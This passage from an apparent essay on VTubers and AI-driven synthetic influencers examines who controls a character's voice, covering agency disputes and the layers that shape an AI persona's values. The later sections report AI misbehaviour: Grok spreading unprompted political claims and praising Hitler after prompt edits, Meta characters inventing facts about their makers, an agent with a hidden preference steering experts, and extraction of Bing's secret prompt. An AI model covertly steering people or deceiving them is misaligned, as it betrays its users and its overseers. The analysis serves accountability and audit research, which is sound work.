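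After that sale, Brud's co-founder Trevor McFedries had a plan that would have limited the owner's control. *New Economies, New Stories*, a profile by Keeley published by one of Brud's investors, describes how fans would join a collective, help write Miquela's story lines and take a share of the income. Whatever happened to the collective, the company still wrote her stories in 2025.

The Chinese Communist Youth League had just as much control over its characters, but its campaign failed. On 17 February 2020, early in the coronavirus epidemic, it introduced two animated idols, Jiangshanjiao and Hongqiman, to its 12 million followers on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Their names came from a poem by Mao Zedong (The China Project, 2020). The league wanted to build political solidarity and asked its followers to make the pair a trending topic. Many instead asked why it was promoting cartoons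 while people were dying. Within a few hours the league had deleted its post, and the characters' page read "Sorry, still need to rest", according to the South China Morning Post.

The most widely shared reply was a question to the female idol: "Jiangshanjiao, do you get your period?" Women treating patients at the centre of the epidemic lacked menstrual supplies, and the question contrasted their treatment with the fuss over a drawing. *Jiangshanjiao, Do You Get Your Period?* (Zhou, 2024) reports that users shared it more than 100,000 times in several hours before censors removed it, which evidently did not save the idols.

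Ridicule worked quickly partly because the characters were new and had no devoted fans to defend them. It also helped that everybody knew who owned them, since the public can restrain an owner only if it knows who the owner is. The league had introduced the idols from its own account, and the joke depended on comparing what the league promoted with what it neglected. If the same two characters had seemed to come from an unknown animation studio, and had mentioned the government's achievements only occasionally, critics would have had much less to mock.

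### Adding and removing performers

Kizuna AI was an early VTuber owned by the Japanese company Activ8. In 2019 Activ8 wanted more from the character than one performer could supply, so it introduced several versions, each with a different voice actress. Its chief executive, Takeshi Osaka, justified this in an open letter to Chinese fans, *致Kizuna AI粉丝们的一封信* ("A letter to Kizuna AI's fans"). He argued that nobody has a single true self, because people are different with a child than in formal company, and that a digital character could therefore have several selves too, including one that talked to Chinese fans. He called the original performer a "voice model", whom the project had found after commissioning the character's designers.

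Fans did not accept that the performer was one component among several. They feared that Activ8 was phasing out the original actress, Nozomi Kasuga, and were also angry about two videos from 6 August that gave the character a facial expression borrowed from pornographic manga. Morrissy (2019) reported that the character's channel on bilibili, a Chinese video site, lost almost 100,000 subscribers in about a week. In the letter, Osaka blamed baseless speculation. According to krazete, a fan who chronicled the affair, the company also said that the newer versions had taken over the channels so that the original could concentrate on music.

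Because the videos and the new voices arrived together, the number of lost subscribers doesn't measure how much fans cared about either one. But the episode does show a limit on the owner's property rights. Activ8 could legally give its character any voice, but much of the audience regarded only one voice as Kizuna AI.

The company also answered complaints in an unusual way, through the character itself. In a video from early 2021, the character angrily insisted that "There's no one behind me!" and that its voice had never changed (Morrissy, 2021, *Kizuna Ai Insists Her Voice Actor Was Never Changed in Recent Video*). The anger was a joke, and fans knew that somebody voiced the character. Still, people had asked a real question about how a company treated a worker, and the character replied by keeping to the story that no such worker existed.

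Three years after the Kizuna AI revolt, the owners of A-SOUL were more cautious about recasting. A-SOUL was a Chinese group of five virtual idols, each played by a human performer in a motion-capture suit. It was run by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and the talent agency Yuehua. On 10 May 2022 the group announced that one of the idols, Carol, would enter "livestream hibernation" because of health and studies. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reports that the management promised that Carol was not leaving the group, that no other performer would play Carol and that no new character would replace Carol.

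In fact Yuehua ended the performer's contract that same day, according to Sixth Tone. Posts from the performer's private accounts then spread widely, accusing the company of bullying and exploitation and describing seven-day weeks for 7,000 yuan (about $1,000) a month. Chinese state television had earlier put Carol's takings for November 2021 alone at 2.14 million yuan. The management denied the rumours on 11 May and apologised to fans. On 14 May it confirmed that the contract was over, again denied any bullying, and published a breakdown of the performer's pay, which it called competitive. It also said that platforms and partners took a share of the income and that the project was losing money.

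Hundreds of thousands of fans unsubscribed in protest. Within four days they got more information than the owners had wanted to give, but they did not get Carol back. TechNode (2022) describes a wider debate about the working conditions of hidden performers. The fans depended on someone with inside knowledge speaking up. Without the performer's posts, they would have had only the notice about health and studies, and the character could have stayed dormant indefinitely.

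### Stopping a performer from speaking

In September 2020 two hololive VTubers, Kiryu Coco and Akai Haato, read out which countries their viewers came from. Both listed Taiwan separately from China, as YouTube's statistics do. According to Taiwan News, Taiwan accounted for seven percent of viewers, and the performers displayed its flag. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, and angry comments soon filled the group's page on bilibili. Cover had a lot to lose in China, since it counted about 4 million fans on bilibili, compared with 4.4 million on YouTube.

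Cover suspended both performers for three weeks. It said in English that neither had acted deliberately but that both had broken its rules by "divulging confidential information and making statements insensitive to certain nationalities" (quoted in Bounding Into Comics, 2020). The confidential information was the viewing statistics. In a case like this, a broad confidentiality rule lets the owner punish a politically awkward remark partly as a leak.

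The English statement mentioned neither China nor Taiwan, according to Quartz. On bilibili, however, Cover declared its support for the "One-China principle", under which Taiwan belongs to China. Readers who compared the versions were furious. Many fans outside China accused Cover of giving in to China, while Chinese fans wanted the declaration added to the versions in other languages.

Three days later Cover apologised for the Chinese statement. Morrissy reports in *Cover Corp Addresses Discrepancy in Chinese Statement Regarding Virtual YouTubers Akai Haato* that the chief executive took a pay cut and the company set up a compliance committee. Cover said it had consulted its Chinese partner and acted urgently because people were threatening the performers' lives. It also barred certain terms from the live chat, saying viewers had been trying to provoke performers into sensitive remarks.

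The fear for the performers' safety was reasonable and may explain the haste, but it does not explain why Cover needed a political declaration that only its Chinese audience would see. Cover made that declaration under its own name rather than having Kiryu Coco or Akai Haato endorse the One-China principle on a stream, where a reluctant performer could have sounded insincere or refused to say the words.

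Fans were a poor restraint on the owner because they wanted opposite things. The first pressure to silence the performers came from viewers, and the owner passed it on. Kiryu Coco left hololive in July 2021. *hololive Virtual YouTuber Kiryu Coco Graduates on July 1* (Morrissy, 2021) reports that Cover was "saddened by her decision". DualShockers' *Kiryu Coco Graduation, Final Stream on Hololive Announced* quotes her telling fans there were "too many things I can't tell you" about her reasons, which gave them very little to act on. Neither statement supports the link people have naturally drawn between her departure and Taiwan.

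Anycolor's dispute with the performer of Selen Tatsuki, a popular English-speaking Nijisanji character, concerned criticism of the owner. Anycolor said it had warned her in May 2023 that it would end her contract if she broke its activity rules again or made misleading statements that harmed its reputation. It said she had been blaming her violations on mismanagement, according to Anime Corner's *Selen Tatsuki, Top Nijisanji Talent, Terminated by Agency*. Many fans saw the dispute differently, and some thought the agency was undermining the performer, whom it had blocked from hosting international events that summer, Tokyo Weekender reports.

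On Christmas Day the performer released a cover of the song "Last Cup of Coffee". Anycolor made the video private within a day, saying it lacked proper authorisation. She asked fans to upload it themselves, which Anycolor called a breach of contract. Anime News Network (2024) reported that on 5 February 2024 Anycolor dismissed her for "multiple breaches of contract and misleading statements", closed the channel's paid memberships and made the character's social media accounts private.

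Two days later, Anycolor told investors in a notice quoted by Siliconera that the financial effect would be "negligible". The same day, the computer hardware brand HYTE ended its projects with Nijisanji, including a collection based on three other characters, according to UnGeek (2024).

About a week after the dismissal, Anycolor came closer to making characters speak for their owner than any other agency in these disputes. Several of its best-known English-speaking VTubers held a stream to give their view of the affair, when Selen no longer had an account to reply from. Anycolor confirmed that it had shown its performers parts of what Selen and her lawyer had sent, because the documents alleged that other performers were involved, and said they had no duty to keep that information confidential (Siliconera reproduces the statement). The VTubers on the stream may well have wanted to defend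 themselves, but they also depended on Anycolor for their characters and channels, so they could have felt pressure even if nobody asked them for anything.

Dot Esports reported that neither the stream nor a video from the chief executive, Riku Tazumi, repaired the damage, and that they sometimes made it worse. Fans knew who owned the characters and discounted what they heard. In the text published by ITmedia, Tazumi apologised for the word "negligible" and called Selen integral to the English branch's growth. Fans and a sponsor had won that apology, but not a reversal of Selen's dismissal.

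### When performers can leave with their audience

Performers have the most power when they can leave together and still reach their followers. On 21 July 2025 Ironmouse, one of the most popular VTubers at the American agency VShojo, announced in a video on her own YouTube channel that she was leaving. She said the agency owed her money and had not passed on money she had raised for the Immune Deficiency Foundation, a charity. Aftermath reports that others, including freelance artists and a composer, also complained of late or missing payments.

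Within about a day, every performer had left and fans had given the charity more than a million dollars, according to Anime Atelier's *VShojo Officially Loses All Talent; Ironmouse Reaches Over $1 Million Donations* (2025). The chief executive, Justin Ignacio, then admitted mismanagement, including spending the charity money, and closed the agency. Anime Atelier's *VShojo Closes; CEO Admits to Spending Charity Funds* (2025) reproduces his statement.

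This dispute was about money, so it doesn't prove that performers would leave over a dishonest script. It does show that a performer's ability to reach followers depends heavily on who controls the channel. Ironmouse could explain herself to the people who already followed her, whereas Anycolor had locked the accounts through which Selen's followers knew the character.

Some agencies have recently handed characters to their performers. When VAllure closed in June 2026, it released all its active characters "at no cost", according to Siliconera (2026). わたげーニュース's *ホリプロ「ねくすとぴあ」が年内終了！新人デビュー4か月で幕* (2026) reports that the Japanese talent company HoriPro is ending its VTuber project at the end of December 2026, four months after a new group's debut, and that its performers will take over the rights and continue independently. These terms are generous, but both companies were giving up characters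 they no longer wanted to run. A profitable agency letting a star leave with the character would be stronger evidence that owners are loosening their control.

Fan loyalty gives performers some bargaining power even inside an agency, since fans' spending supports most of the business. But fans have to be willing to use their influence, and someone has to tell them when there is a reason to. In most of these disputes, fans reacted to something they could notice themselves, such as a new voice or a missing video. They would notice nothing if a company asked a well-treated performer to occasionally praise its investor's products.

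### Why naming the owner need not name the performer

A rule that forced VTubers to give their legal names would do serious harm, even if hidden performers are an important check on owners and people might therefore want to know who they are. In 2020, Cover's performers received death threats over a flag on a chart, and such threats are more dangerous for someone whose address is easy to find. Many performers also want to keep their work separate from their private lives, much as singers and comedians with stage names do.

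The harassment has continued. Cover handled 116 cases of defamation and other violations of its performers' rights in 2023 and 252 in 2024, according to COVER Corp.'s *Announcement of Measures Taken to Combat Defamation and Other Infringements of Rights* for 2023 and its 2025 edition for 2024. Better reporting could account for some of the increase, and the totals cover much more than attempts to expose performers' identities. *COVER reaches settlement with minor who spread false rumors about hololive VTuber* (Zotomayor, 2026) reports that the minor's guardians agreed in October 2026 to pay damages for false rumours about a hololive performer. The next month Anycolor announced a settlement of 1 million yen with someone it had identified through a court order, according to GameBusiness.jp's *ANYCOLOR、にじさんじ所属ライバーへの権利侵害で示談成立* (2026).

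These cases also show that agencies can protect performers in ways that a lone streamer would struggle to afford. Viewers sometimes have no good way to tell this protection from control. In October 2025 Akai Haato talked on a stream about her personal life and her time at hololive, and viewers began spreading clips. Siliconera reports that Cover announced she would take a break because of her mental state, a decision she had reached with her family's help, and said it would act against defamation and rumours. Cover may simply have been protecting her, but a company that wanted to end an embarrassing conversation could take the same steps.

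Anonymity can also benefit the owner. An anonymous performer finds it harder to complain in public, and may find it harder to get her next job because she can't easily point to her best-known work. This is a good reason to let performers choose whether to identify themselves, and to limit confidentiality terms that take away that choice.

Followers who want to judge a character's motives mostly need to know who can give it instructions. A notice could read "Cover owns this character" and, if a drinks company paid for a stream, name that company too. It wouldn't need to identify the performer, whose legal name would add almost nothing.

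A strict rule about naming owners is difficult to apply to VTubers who work alone, because the owner is also the performer. The performers who took over their characters from VAllure are now in that position, and the rule would reveal their legal names. A sensible rule could let them state publicly that the performer owns the character, and give a legal name only to the platform or a regulator. Posts would still have to name any sponsor. An agency could abuse this exception by presenting a company character as independent, so someone would have to check the claim, and the stored names would need good protection against leaks.

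### What would settle how much restraint remains

Public disputes are a biased sample. They include cases where a performer or an audience resisted loudly enough for journalists to notice, but not those where a performer read the script without complaint or an owner quietly dropped a request. A few famous disputes are therefore not enough to estimate how often owners get their way.

The most useful evidence would be contracts showing whether a performer may refuse a sponsor or a political message without losing the character, and what she may say publicly after leaving. Researchers could then ask performers and writers, in a confidential survey, how often owners had requested something they thought misleading and what happened when they objected. If most refusals succeeded without penalty, performers would be a much stronger check on owners than the public record suggests. If hardly anyone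 had refused, researchers would need to find out why, since performers and writers might have been afraid to, or owners might rarely have asked for anything objectionable.

A comparison between agencies could separate those explanations. Some performers own their characters and others don't, and a few have recently switched. If the same performers turned down more sponsors or criticised their business partners more freely once they owned the character, that would be good evidence that not owning it had held them back. The comparison would have to allow for money, because newly independent performers may need sponsors more than before.

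A test of whether fans restrain covert persuasion would need a case in which they learned that an owner had been steering a character's opinions, while the voice, the drawings and the performer's treatment stayed the same. A large and lasting loss of followers would suggest that owners have reason to fear exposure. If followers didn't care, the revolts over Kizuna AI, Carol and Selen would be strong evidence of loyalty to performers but very weak evidence of resistance to covert persuasion. In that case, an owner that replaced the performer with a language model would have removed a more dependable restraint than the fans.

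## AI-driven personas: who sets their values

An owner who replaces a VTuber's performer with a language model no longer has to worry that the performer will refuse a line, complain in public or walk out, as happened in several of the agency disputes. But the owner also gives up some control, because nobody writes or approves an AI-driven persona's individual replies, and the model usually has habits and refusals that a different company trained into it. If a persona won't recommend a miracle cure, the model's developer may have trained it to refuse, regardless of what the owner wanted.

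The values that matter to a persona's followers are the consistent patterns in what it recommends, criticises and leaves out. Whether the model believes what it says makes no difference to a follower who buys a product it recommends. Six layers of decisions shape these patterns.

| Layer | Who decides | Who can normally see the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The model's developer | Some of the developer's staff; outsiders see whatever principles and test results it publishes |
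| Usage rules | The developer | Everyone, though not how strictly the developer enforces them |
| System prompt | The owner | The owner's staff; followers only if someone publishes or extracts it |
| Memory of each follower | The owner, or a supplier of its software | The owner; the follower only if the owner allows it |
| Filters | The developer, the owner and the platform | Whoever runs the filter; followers see only the result |
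| Selection by engagement or sales | The owner picks the measure, and followers' clicks pick the winner | The owner sees the scores, but possibly nobody sees the pattern |

### Training and the developer's rules

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing, and picks up attitudes that nobody chose individually. The developer then rewards it for the kinds of answer the developer prefers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains how the company uses this second stage to train its model Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth. The company reinforces this training with a system prompt on its own chat site, Claude.ai. An owner who builds a persona on the same model elsewhere writes a different system prompt, so only the training is sure to carry over. Anthropic's scores of 95% and 96% for even-handedness therefore don't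 show how its models would behave if an owner told them to play a character with strong opinions.

Developers can also steer a model's politics, and some train models specifically to persuade. Elon Musk, who owns the chatbot Grok, accused it of "parroting legacy media" and spent weeks promising to overhaul it, according to PolitiFact. The Decoder (2025) reported in August that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had hired a right-wing activist to address complaints about "woke AI". Followers of a persona built on Grok or a Meta model would have no obvious way to tell whether such decisions had changed its answers.

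The developer also sets usage rules that bind the persona's owner. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit deceit, impersonation and political campaigning. They also bar customers from implying that an AI holds professional credentials, which would rule out the AI-generated doctors who sell supplements. No clause explicitly requires a persona to disclose that it is AI. The owner of Petra, the invented woman with the face cream, could argue that an unlabelled character is fiction. OpenAI could disagree and treat it as deceit, and it would have the final say.

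OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbid anyone, including people unconnected with a campaign, from mass-producing messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI also bans public campaign chatbots, fake endorsements and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), but it lets people use AI to draft a speech or script that a person will deliver. A persona that tells its followers to vote for a party would therefore break the rules, though a candidate could read out the same words. The rules apply less clearly to a persona that only keeps saying immigration is too high, because it names no candidate or party.

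An older, archived version of Anthropic's policy prohibited using its products to promote any political "candidate, party, issue or position", and separately banned fake personas that mislead people about where a message comes from. The company later narrowed the political ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. It said users had found that the blanket ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. An openly artificial character couldn't have campaigned about immigration under the older rule, but it probably can now if its owner hides nothing.

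The clearest disclosure rule was in an earlier version of the *Acceptable Use Policy* of xAI, the company that developed Grok. It barred users from misleading people about the "nature and source" of the model's output and required them to disclose their use of AI "as applicable". The current rules, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), cover businesses and developers as well as ordinary users, and a persona's owner can lose their account for breaking them.

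How much these rules restrain an owner depends on whether the developer notices a violation and whether the owner can switch to another developer's model. Anthropic tests its models against simulated users who try, step by step, to run influence operations with fake personas. In April 2026 it reported that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 90% and 94% of these tests. It also monitors models in use, but a patient owner would presumably get some material through.

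Switching to another supplier's model is even easier. In January 2024 OpenAI cut off Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group supporting his campaign. *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* describes the group's reported plan to try again with an open-source model. When an owner runs such a model on its own computers, the developer doesn't monitor its use, and the owner can retrain the model to stop refusing particular requests.

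### The owner's instructions

An owner controls a persona most directly through its system prompt. One added sentence affects every conversation at once, and only the person who adds it has to know. Suppose Petra answers private messages and its system prompt includes two lines: "If a follower mentions dry skin, say what helped you" and "Change the subject if anyone asks about allergic reactions." Followers might eventually notice the first instruction, because Petra would mention the cream so often. The second would be much harder to notice, because each follower would see only one slightly evasive chat.

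The best-documented cases of this kind involve Grok, a chatbot with an account on the social network X. Grok isn't an invented person, but it shows what happens when someone edits the prompt of an AI that speaks in public. In February 2025 it briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

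In May 2025 Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who hadn't asked about it. xAI said in a statement, reprinted by VentureBeat, that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In the statement, xAI said the change violated its policies but did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to set up a team to watch for problems around the clock.

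If xAI's account is accurate, twice in about three months one person was able to change what a widely used chatbot told the public about politics without the company's permission. A human performer would have had to agree to say the new lines. The public found out about the May change mainly because it affected conversations that had nothing to do with South Africa. If it had affected only conversations already about South Africa, far fewer people would have been suspicious.

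A study by Anthropic suggests that subtler instructions can work. In the study, which Lasser (2026) describes in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, human experts worked with an AI agent whose system prompt gave it a secret preference. The experts' decisions matched that preference 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Lasser notes that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and expects people to be harder to steer on questions that matter to them. The result may therefore apply better to a follower chatting about moisturiser than to one deciding how to vote.

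Grok's failures in July 2025 had a different cause. Late on 7 July, xAI released an update that accidentally brought back some old instructions. Grok then produced antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company found the cause by removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the lines xAI blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging".

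None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. By xAI's account, they made Grok put being engaging ahead of its core values and repeat whatever hatred was already in a thread. Most owners of a synthetic influencer would be willing to write "keep it engaging" in a system prompt, so an owner can give a persona opinions the owner never intended. Musk put part of the blame on training. He wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model (quoted in Maginative, 2025). He was not a neutral witness, but he controlled both the prompt and the model and still could not easily use the prompt to correct the model.

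### Asking the persona who made it

Followers can't rely on a persona to tell them about its owner, as Meta's AI characters show. Meta launched 28 of them in 2023, including Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two". Their accounts stopped posting in early 2024, but people could still chat with them. When the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked Liv about its creators, it replied that the team was "predominantly white", had no Black members and had admitted to lacking "diverse references". Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) includes these replies without confirming them.

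There is little reason to think Liv had any information about the team. Language models often give plausible answers to leading questions about their makers, whether or not they were given the facts. Another character, "Grandpa Brian", said it had lied about its background and taken "a shortcut with the truth", according to PetaPixel's *Meta Purges AI-Generated Facebook and Instagram Accounts Amid Backlash* (2025). The model produced this confession in the same way as the false story, even though the confession seems to reveal how the character really works.

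Meta deleted all 28 profiles on 3 January 2025, soon after angry posts about them spread widely. It said it did this to fix a bug that stopped people from blocking the characters. The outcry led Meta to remove the accounts but not to explain who had written them or what instructions they had.

Human owners can be just as confusing. In September 2026 the streamer N3on announced a never-ending broadcast by an AI version of himself, "powered by GPT-6 Astra". The same day he told critics that "it's not AI". Ocho (2026), in *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself*, quotes both statements but does not resolve the contradiction. N3on is a real person, so the stream was a digital copy rather than a synthetic influencer, but his viewers likewise had no reliable way to learn from the performance or its owner who or what was producing the words.

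### Memory and filters

When a persona chats privately, its software can save facts about each follower and add the relevant ones to the model's instructions before each reply. The owner, or whoever supplies the software, decides what to save. If a follower tells Petra that she is dreading her sister's wedding because of her skin, a harmless system might note the wedding and later ask how it went. A system designed to sell might save the worry and bring it up two weeks before the date. The system prompt could be identical in both cases, so an auditor who read only the prompt would miss the difference.

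OpenAI forbids its customers from profiling a person's private or sensitive information without that person's authorisation. But followers who tell a character about their lives may well have accepted terms that allow it to store what they say.

Filters check a reply before followers see it, and may block or replace it. Developers, owners and platforms can each add their own. Even an owner may know little about a platform's decision, as Neuro-sama's ban in January 2023 shows. When asked about the Holocaust during a stream on 28 December 2022, the AI streamer replied, "I'm not sure if I believe it." Twitch prohibits genocide denial (Anime News Network, 2023). About two weeks after the stream, Twitch banned the channel for two weeks for "hateful conduct".

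The remark is the obvious explanation for the ban, but Vedal, Neuro-sama's developer, wrote when it began that he was "not sure why" it had happened and would appeal. Twitch had punished him for a sentence nobody had written, and he did not know exactly which one. Kotaku Australia (2023) reports that he planned to spend the two weeks on "improvements and upgrades". Hundreds of fans took the character's side, replying with crying emojis, and one fan account asked Twitch to "free my girl". Neuro-sama was still streaming in November 2026, when it played Uno with three guests, according to The Daily Superchat's *Neuro-sama Plays Uno With Amalee, Geega and Matarakan*.

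Larger owners write down what their staff should treat as acceptable. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages for the staff and contractors who build and train its chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (2025), which carries the Reuters report, describes rules that let chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The rules also let chatbots write that a living member of the British royal family had chlamydia, if they added that this was untrue.

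Followers can't always tell when a persona's answers are being filtered. Under one chatbot rule, if a user asked for a picture of a topless Taylor Swift covering her breasts with her hands, the chatbot could instead draw her holding "an enormous fish". The user would notice that substitution, but a persona's owner could make a much subtler one by having the persona answer a slightly different question from the one a follower asked.

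Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on romantic conversations with children, Meta called them erroneous and removed them. It did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version. The public learned about one of the largest sets of rules for AI characters through a leak and can't check what replaced it.

Written rules also don't guarantee good behaviour. In January 2026 Grok published sexualised images of minors on X, apparently in breach of its own policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). In November 2026 the news site 404 Media found that Meta's Muse chatbot produced explicit roleplay and images resembling real women, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women*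 (2026). These cases are evidence of what owners fail to prevent, which may differ a good deal from what they want.

### Opinions that nobody chose

An owner can end up with an opinionated persona without having any opinions themselves. Because generating another character is cheap, an owner could launch fifty, keep the one that sells the most cream and delete the rest.

Suppose the owner shows each of the fifty personas to 1,000 viewers. The personas' true purchase rates follow a bell curve with an average of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A persona with a true rate of 1.0% won't get exactly ten buyers every time. With 1,000 viewers, this chance variation has a standard deviation of about 0.315 points. Together, the two sources of variation give the measured rates a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.315²), or about 0.435 points.

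The best of fifty draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured rate should be around 1.98%. About 48% of the winner's lead, 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.315²), reflects a real difference, and the rest is luck. The winner's expected true rate is therefore 1.0 + 0.48 × 0.98, or about 1.47%. With one cheap test, the owner has found a persona that should sell nearly 50% more than the average one.

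Suppose that ten of the fifty are scornful of dermatologists, and that scorn raises the true purchase rate by 0.3 points on average, with the overall spread unchanged. One of those ten will win slightly more than half the time, although they are only a fifth of the total. The owner can then generate fifty variations on the winner and repeat the test. After a few rounds, the persona may tell a large audience not to trust doctors, even though nobody wrote that down as a policy and the owner might honestly deny wanting it.

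The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If personas hardly differ in how well they sell, luck mostly decides which one wins. If contempt for doctors puts buyers off, selection will remove it. An owner can also reject the winning persona, but only if someone reads its posts and the owner is willing to give up the extra sales.

A business that Semafor investigated in September 2026 has some of the same features. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes "ghost creators", whose nearly identical, sensationalised videos attack Democrats and reach millions. AI writes the scripts and paid actors read them. According to the headline, the business "cashed in" on America's divided politics, so money is at least part of the motive. If attacking Republicans had paid better, a purely commercial owner would have made those videos instead. The case also shows that using a human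 actor does little to restrain an owner if the actor is hired to read a script and can easily be replaced.

### Whether an AI persona is easier to audit

There is a good argument that AI personas are more accountable than human performers. An agency can tell a performer in private to be nicer about an investor and leave no record. A language model's instructions have to be written down, and its owner can log every reply. An investigator can also test the model in a way that isn't possible with the person behind a VTuber, by asking it the same question a thousand times, deleting one line of the system prompt and asking again. xAI's engineers did roughly this in July 2025 and identified three short instructions as the cause of Grok's offensive posts.

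The argument is right about what is possible, but it assumes access that few outsiders have. In May 2025 *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* found that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies checked that had made their system prompts public. Users have sometimes tricked chatbots into revealing theirs, including Microsoft's instruction that its Bing chatbot keep its internal name, "Sydney", secret. An extracted prompt is weak evidence, though, because the model may have made parts of it up. OpenAI's rules also forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who probed a persona through an OpenAI account might lose it.

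A published system prompt is useful only if someone can confirm that it matches what the model actually received. Two months before the July failures, xAI had promised to publish its prompts, but the failures came from an update that pulled in old instructions.

A proper audit would need the complete instructions that reached the model, including anything the software added, and a record of who changed them and when. The auditor would also need the exact version of the model, so that rerunning a conversation would be a fair test, along with the filters and the replies they blocked. To detect pressure on individual followers, the auditor would have to read a sample of private conversations and the saved notes about those people, which requires strict privacy protections. To detect selection among personas, the auditor would need records of the ones the owner discarded and the measure used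 to choose between them. Many owners probably don't keep these records, since a deleted persona has no commercial use.

Publishing internal rulebooks would help too. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called Meta's leaked standards "grim", but argued that such documents are among the best guides to how a system is likely to behave, and wanted AI companies to be more open about these decisions. Outside testing can fill part of the gap. In January 2026, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Grok through its app, its website and its account on X, and rated the risk "Unacceptable" (*AI Risk Assessment*, 2026). Outsiders can run tests like this without anyone's permission and show that a product behaves badly, but they can't tell from the results whether the cause is the training, the prompt or a broken filter.

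### How to find out who is in charge

Researchers could separate the developer's influence from the owner's with a fairly simple experiment. They would run the system prompts of twenty working personas on several different models and repeatedly ask every combination the same questions about products and politics. If the opinions stayed the same across models, the owner's prompt would be mostly responsible for them, and followers would mainly need to know who the owner was. If the opinions changed with the model, followers would also have reason to ask who had trained it.

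The experiment should include requests that a decent performer might refuse, such as denying being an AI, hiding a sponsor or exploiting a follower's grief. How often each model complied would show whether its developer's training can substitute for a performer's conscience. The experiment should also include models that owners can download and retrain, because owners with the most to hide have the most reason to use them.

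Measuring selection would require owners' test records. If the personas that owners kept held noticeably different opinions from the personas they deleted, and no instruction explained the difference, that would be strong evidence that the opinions resulted from selection for sales or engagement.

Researchers could also test the claim about auditing by secretly giving some personas a bias, through the prompt in some cases and through training or selection in others, and asking auditors to find it. One group of auditors could only chat with the personas, a second would also get the prompts, and a third would get the full records. Another group would look for the same biases in human performers who had received private instructions. If the auditors with full records found most of the biases and those who could only chat found few, regulators would have a strong reason to require owners to keep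 such records and open them to inspection.

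## Whether synthetic influencers change what people buy

Control over a synthetic influencer has little commercial value unless the character changes what followers do. Studies of whether these characters work measure three different things: attention (views, likes and comments), purchase intention (what people say they would buy, usually in a questionnaire straight after seeing a post), and actual purchases. Most researchers measure attention or intention, which is much easier than getting sales data from a company.

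Attention and purchases can even come from different people. Men account for 54% of the viewing time on Anycolor's YouTube channels, but women hold 71% of the company's registered customer accounts, according to markoyamashita (2026), in *AnyColor's FY2026 Q4 and full fiscal report dashboard and metrics*. A purchase also doesn't prove influence by itself, because a follower who buys the face cream Petra recommends may have been about to buy it anyway.

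People's own accounts of why they bought something are weak evidence. Digiday cites a survey of 2,001 young Americans by the marketing platform Whop, in which 33% said they had made a purchasing decision because of an AI influencer, but only 40% followed a virtual influencer. Unless many of the buyers were non-followers, more than four in five followers had bought something because of one, which is hard to believe. Many respondents probably interpreted the question loosely.

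Brands, which have money at stake, have become less interested in synthetic influencers. On Collabstr, a platform that matches brands with influencers, 86% of brands agreed to include AI creators in their campaigns in October 2024, but only 60% did by the following summer. Lil Miquela lost 141,837 followers in a year and ranked in the 14th percentile for engagement on Instagram. But Collabstr's co-founder attributed the fall in demand to fear of a backlash against AI, so the fall isn't good evidence that the characters fail to sell products.

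### Synthetic and human influencers compared

*A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers* (Chu, Looi and Liu, 2026) pooled 46 experiments. Participants liked the virtual influencers and their messages less than the human ones. However, they were about as likely to say they would act on a virtual influencer's message as on a human's, and the same was true of their actual behaviour when researchers measured it. The human advantage was negligible when the character had a large following, but bigger when the following was small or the researchers didn't mention it.

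This is the best direct comparison, and it suggests that a character can be less likeable than a human without being less persuasive. But "behaviour" in an experiment may be a click rather than a purchase. Another review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (2025), covers 135 experiments and found that social media influencers were more effective than virtual influencers, celebrities and brands' own posts. It combined engagement with purchase intention, so a gap in engagement could explain much of the difference between the two reviews' results.

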